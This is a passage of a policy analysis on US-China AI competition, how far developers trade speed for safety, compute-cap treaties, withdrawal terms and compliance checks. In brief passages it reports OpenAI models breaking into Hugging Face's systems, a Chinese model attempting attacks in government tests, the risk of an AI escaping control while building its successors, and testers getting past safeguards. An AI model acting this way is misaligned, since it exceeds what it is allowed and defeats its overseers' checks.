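A company feels the most pressure from its nearest competitor. Suppose the leader has an American competitor one month behind it and a Chinese one six months behind. If the Chinese company fell two years behind, the leader could still wait only a month before the American competitor caught up. But if all the American companies agreed to slow down together, they would have two years, instead of six months, before the Chinese company caught up.

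Amodei likewise wrote in September that companies in democracies can slow down together only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. The lags measured in 2026 would give them four to eight months, well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. China thus limits how far American companies could slow down as a group, but it does much less to explain why each of them hurries now.

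Anthropic's own rules support this reading. Its promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead over every competitor, whatever their nationality. Because OpenAI and Google are close competitors, Anthropic could not count on having that lead even if every Chinese developer shut down.

Pressure from investors is harder to separate from pressure from rivals, because investors reward whichever company is winning. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. He evidently expected public shareholders to make that work more difficult. Anthropic did go public, and Karpf took this as a sign that Amodei's worries are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions. The company began trading on 19 November and announced the six-week delay eleven days later, so going public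 did not immediately make it less willing to wait. A better test will come when it has to explain both a delay and poor quarterly results to shareholders.

If China were far behind, individual companies would probably still face most of the pressure to cut safety. The main change would be that opponents of a law slowing every American developer would lose their best argument.

### When governments cite China

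That argument has a mixed record. Opponents used it against California's 2024 safety-testing bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

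Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules defended it partly as a way to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and New York then passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

President Trump responded to the September 2026 proposals with a burst of posts about winning the AI race. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts. But by the end of November, the White House had published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

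Fear of China has delayed or weakened safety rules more often than it has stopped them. But the rules that survived are disclosure rules that place little burden on developers. No American government has yet required a developer to hold back a finished model for months to make it safer, and fear of falling behind would have the most influence in a dispute over that kind of rule.

Beijing makes a similar trade-off between safety and competitiveness. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA, the association that represents China in AI safety talks, gave the country a voice abroad without imposing binding safety requirements that might make Chinese developers less competitive.

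### How careful Chinese developers are

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests, but UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results do not show whose safeguards were stronger. Better evidence of a gap comes from the earlier test, in which a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did.

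Nationality may not be the main reason some developers cut safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, and Google DeepMind got C. The Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, but so did the American developers Meta and xAI. Alibaba, which is also Chinese, got D−.

Publishing a model's weights also gives a company less reason to build safeguards, because users can train refusals away. Moonshot planned from the start to publish Kimi K3's weights. If it had spent extra months on refusals, it would have lost customers and protected few people for long.

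There are some signs of caution in China. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. Some members of CnAISDA test whether models would help users make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, even though it was trying to catch up. But simple tricks still defeated the model's safeguards, so either two weeks was too short or Z.ai did not use the time well.

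### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it in March 2023, when no rival had a public model as good. This is probably the best early example of a company using its lead to work on safety. But the work also made GPT-4 more useful, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to do it.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. By waiting, Anthropic lost an early place in the market and delayed the race by a few months at most.

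Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start, and it continued its own development in the meantime. It disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Holding back a powerful model's release addresses the danger of criminals using it, but if the danger is an AI system that helps build its own successors and then escapes control, the developer also has to hold back its own use of the model. The November delay is more significant for this second danger because it also covers some internal use.

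The companies have given up weeks or months of their leads for safety, but never close to the year or two that Amodei wants. No developer has had a secure two-year lead since the AI boom began, so Amodei's argument that a longer American lead would make developers more cautious is untested.

Release dates could be better evidence if developers also published when they finished training each model. Researchers could then compare the wait before each release with the developer's lead over its nearest competitor at the time. If premise 2 is right, the waits should be longer when the lead is larger. Researchers would need to allow for other causes of delay, such as a shortage of chips to serve customers. They would also want to know what the developer did during the wait, for example how often testers got past a model's classifiers at the start and at the end. METR's staff inside Anthropic may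 be able to see much of this, though Anthropic could redact some of it.

Anthropic is already facing one test of whether rivalry makes developers cut safety. Its six weeks end around 11 January 2027, and it has set itself a 15 January deadline for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly stronger model before then and Anthropic still waits for its classifiers to pass, that will be the best evidence yet that a developer can put safety first without a lead. If Anthropic launches early, before the classifiers meet its own standard, premise 2 will look much stronger.

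## Whether a safety agreement can hold as more actors catch up

American developers have held models back for weeks or months without an agreement. Holding them back for years would require an agreement that also binds China and lasts while other countries and companies learn to build the same systems.

### How spread weakens an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, their agreement might be enough at first, since MIRI researchers estimate that the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. After that, the two governments would have to bring in a third, and later a fourth and a fifth, and any member might leave. If each member has a 2% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all of them remain after five years is 82% with two members and 36% with ten.

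Some agreements survive departures. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined and then gave notice again, and the other parties stayed in. But each country that cuts its emissions does some good whatever the rest do, whereas a single developer outside an AI agreement could cause the disaster that everyone else had made sacrifices to prevent. Agreements with many members also tend to be lax. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due that February.

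A country outside the agreement gains from everyone else's restraint. A country three years behind the leaders normally stays behind because they keep advancing, but if they stop, it catches up in three years and is ahead in the fourth. It can also take in researchers and investors whose work the members have banned.

As more actors catch up, members of a safety agreement may leave for fear of being overtaken. Suppose a government assigns a score of 0 if everyone complies, −2 if it alone breaks the agreement, −6 if it and a rival both break it, and −10 if it complies while a rival secretly pulls ahead. If p is the chance that all the others comply, the expected score is −10(1 − p) for complying and −2p − 6(1 − p) for breaking the agreement. Complying is better only if p is above two thirds. With one other member, the government has to be about 67% sure that member will comply. With five others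 that decide independently, it has to be about 92% sure of each, and with twenty, about 98%. The scores are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As the number of members grows, each needs better evidence that every other member will comply.

A fixed cap also restrains its members less each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, must fall after t years to

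C = 10²⁴ / 3^t

to hold capability level. After three years that is 10²⁴ / 27, or about 3.7×10²² FLOP.

| Years after signing | Cap that holds capability level (FLOP) | Time 16 H100s need to reach it | What a run at the original cap could match (FLOP, at the starting efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3×10²³ | 8 months | 3×10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ | 12 weeks | 9×10²⁴ |
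| 3 | 3.7×10²² | 27 days | 2.7×10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2×10²² | 9 days | 8.1×10²⁵ |

If members left the cap unchanged, anyone could legally build a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after a year. If they lowered it every year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in just over four years. MIRI's draft requires no approval below that level, so the agreement would by then have to cover university laboratories and small companies. Each reduction would also give members another chance to refuse.

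Limits on research could slow the efficiency gains that force the compute cap down. Scher expects a criminal ban to leave at most a tenth of the research effort. If a tenth remained and efficiency improved at a tenth of its former pace, the cap would need to fall only to about 7×10²³ FLOP after three years. A cap can therefore last much longer if members can also check one another's research, which is harder than counting chips.

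### When members may leave

Governments rarely sign agreements they cannot leave. Finke reviewed the terms for ending earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the agreements set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. This is a serious gap for AI, since a pause is usually meant to last until developers know how to continue safely.

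The missile defence treaty shows how the spread of missiles to other actors can end an agreement between two powers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, and President George W. Bush's stated reasons included the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, neither of which had been party to the treaty.

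Finke bases his recommended notice period on a similar case. A country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Once it finishes, it will be roughly level with the leading members, who need to be free to train larger models by then to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre allows 12 months to build it, but one developer finished a frontier site in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

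The reasoning works only if members notice the building site at once. If they take two months to find it and decide what to do, they will be free to train two months after the outsider. The reasoning also assumes a high cap, roughly the amount of compute that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under MIRI's much lower cap, the outsider wouldn't need a new data centre. About 400 H100s, which would have cost some $12.5 million at 2025 prices, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. No practical notice period is short enough for that, so an agreement with a low cap has to keep outsiders from getting the chips.

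Short notice is also risky, because a member planning to break out can prepare quietly and then give its rivals only four months' warning. The country with the most chips would gain most from this, so China would probably want a longer notice period than the United States. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Members might still be able to leave, because international law lets a state withdraw from a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up would probably qualify.

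He also considers how members could decide that it was safe to relax the cap, and rates each possible test.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the real danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
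| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The tests that are easiest to check are worse at measuring danger. If the limits were due to end on a fixed date, companies could spend the last year getting ready to race, and if lifting them depended on a lack of accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could stage some. Judging safety research directly is better but easy to get wrong. Finke describes a trial in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a single method that got past a model's safeguards on all ten harmful requests. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

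His own proposal leaves the question to a new organisation, which would have five years to recommend conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could therefore end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension. If efficiency tripled each year, then after those five years a training run at an unchanged compute cap would produce what had taken 243 times as much compute when the agreement began.

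### Checking that others comply

Governments could check compliance in four main ways.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who owns large stocks of advanced chips | Smuggled chips, and domestic ones in countries that keep their output secret | Sales records, licences and audits |
| Inspecting data centres | Large or declared sites and the chips inside | Hidden sites, and small ones linked over a network | Satellites and spies; treaty inspections of nuclear and chemical plants, but not of AI sites |
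| Monitoring on the chip | Whether a chip is training a model or running one, and perhaps which one | Undeclared chips and disguised work | Parts of the technology, none ready for use between rivals |
| Checking research | Banned projects inside known organisations | Small secret teams, and AI systems doing the research | Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying |

Inspectors counting chips have to start from poor records, as Nvidia's trouble in tracing Megaspeed's chips shows. If a government hid 1% of a million H100s, it would have 10,000 chips that inspectors didn't know about. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take them 19 months. So inspectors who have counted 99% of the chips can enforce an agreement against the very largest runs, but can do almost nothing to enforce a low cap.

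The largest data centres are hard to hide, but 10,000 chips draw only 13 to 18 megawatts, less than many factories, so satellite images alone would not reveal them. Inspectors would need to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any facility in a member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. According to Scher, no government has ever used this provision, so it does not show how a nuclear power would react to such a demand.

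MIRI's draft does not require monitoring for clusters of 16 H100s or fewer. Four such clusters in separate towns could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months if their owner could link them without losing speed, but today's methods lose speed over long distances. Scher suggests that an agreement might ban research into better methods, since they would undermine the checks.

Monitoring on the chip would show inspectors what a declared data centre was doing without revealing its customers' files. Training and running a model use power and memory differently, so software could tell them apart. A ban on particular kinds of research would be harder to monitor, because a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one. A stricter approach would let chips run only approved models. The nearest precedent is the locks that publishers put on films and music, which Scher notes have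 a poor record. All of this still needs substantial engineering, and both governments would have to trust the result.

Scher focuses mostly on research and considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company, and academics or small groups acting on their own. For companies, he favours having AI read their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The United States has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run. If a secret team found a better method on a few chips, it would want to use it on a big cluster, where inspectors would notice the unfamiliar method.

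He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would probably work best against secret state projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and add asylum for informants and their families. Governments could set up such schemes quickly, and could also start interviewing researchers and requiring AI company staff to sign statements that they know of no banned work.

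All of these depend on people knowing about the project. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. A secret project would then need a data centre and a strong model but very few scientists, so fewer people could reveal it, and hidden data centres are already the hardest thing to find. He suggests keeping models poor at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. But frontier models already write most of the leading companies' code, and the weights of some strong ones are public, so this precaution has probably come too late for existing models.

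### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Both governments back two commitments on AI: to hold talks about it and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

On 19 May China's foreign ministry said Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Washington published nothing equivalent at the time. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together" on guardrails, which he called standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

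*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that both governments announced the incident channel and another round of talks by November on 26 September. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said Xi had accepted the term. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. It is unclear whether the channel would have covered OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. A channel for such cases would still be useful, because it would let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

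The reported agreements from Shenzhen rest on American accounts. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought AI should have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

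Beijing's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general. On AI, it gives only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or the talks due that month. China may well accept the principle of human control over military AI, since Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new commitment would work.

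Trump's position is unclear. Two days before the September announcement, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). On the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he also told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might hold AI back. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An inspectorate with power over American data centres would be a form of global governance.

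Even with more political will, the two governments would struggle to carry out a detailed agreement. The Asia Society briefing argues that in both countries, expertise in frontier models and the authority to act on it belong to different people. CAISI can test American models but cannot stop a release. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can decline. China has no body clearly responsible for judging the risks of frontier models. The two governments' earlier AI dialogue opened in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue under the next American president. The briefing argues that this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without technical support.

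The briefing predicts that a looser set of arrangements would take at least one to two years of work, starting with dangers that both sides already recognise, such as biological weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between government experts, with no bargaining, until the two sides trust each other enough to discuss red lines. This is probably the most either government would accept now. But if efficiency triples each year, any given cap would become nine times as permissive during two years of trust-building, before anyone had agreed to it.

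### Whether chip controls help or poison the talks

The United States announced its restrictions on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. The controls did not stop the two sides from talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm, hour-long meeting, and Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety.

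Export controls may still have made an agreement less likely. In May, shortly after Washington eased some controls, including those on the H200, China announced a new dialogue. In November, after Washington tightened them, China reported nothing new on AI. But three meetings are too few to show that the changes in controls caused the different outcomes. The first two meetings were full state visits, while the third took place on the sidelines of a larger summit, and Trump's dislike of regulation could by itself explain the lack of progress.

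Supporters of controls see them as leverage. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, recommends combining targeted dialogue with "maximum pressure". Pressure can produce a safety agreement only if accepting limits would relieve it, as in Belfield's plan to supply chips to countries that supervise their developers. Washington has made no such offer, and Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

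Washington is also using some of this leverage for other purposes. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists describe how the United States relaxed some chip rules and China suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026. The United States can't trade the same chip concession again for safety inspections. Access to American chips is also becoming less valuable to China. Bessent said Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was many years behind, so better chips might still tempt it, but a safety agreement will be easier to reach before Huawei can fill its customers' orders.

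Export controls have both helped and hindered efforts to count advanced chips. Licences and monthly reports create records of who has bought the chips and where they are. But Chinese buyers who cannot get a licence turn to smugglers, who falsify those records, or to Huawei, whose factories no foreign inspector can enter. If China joined an agreement in return for legal imports, the incentive to smuggle would weaken and inspectors could begin with accurate records of new chips, though they would still have to find the old ones. The controls could therefore support an agreement if Washington tied them to safety, but on present terms they mostly encourage China to hide chips that inspectors would later need to count.

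### Middle powers as members or spoilers

A treaty between Washington and Beijing would soon need the participation of the countries that supply and host chips. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan stayed out and kept selling freely, another actor outside the treaty could buy the equipment for the kind of training run that worries Finke. All four have close ties to the United States, so they would probably join, but their companies would lose sales and might expect compensation.

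Host countries have more reason to hesitate, because they want the investment. ByteDance was reportedly deploying 36,000 chips in Malaysia. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight hours. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but an agreement with a low cap could not work unless Malaysia provided inspectors or admitted foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in a similar position. Staying out of the agreement would be most profitable for these countries when members began shutting down large runs, because foreign developers would be looking for somewhere else to train.

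Washington currently gives these countries little say in setting the rules. It asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. The two leaders are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China, meanwhile, formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. Beijing could use those ties to bring its partners into an agreement, or to build a rival group that the United States would not trust to carry out inspections.

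Middle powers could also make an agreement easier to run. American and Chinese officials would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and might more readily accept inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

Governments that run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid foreign interference would be harder to persuade to join, because MIRI's draft agreement would open many of those machines to inspectors. They would probably ask for guaranteed access to American models before they agreed to inspections.
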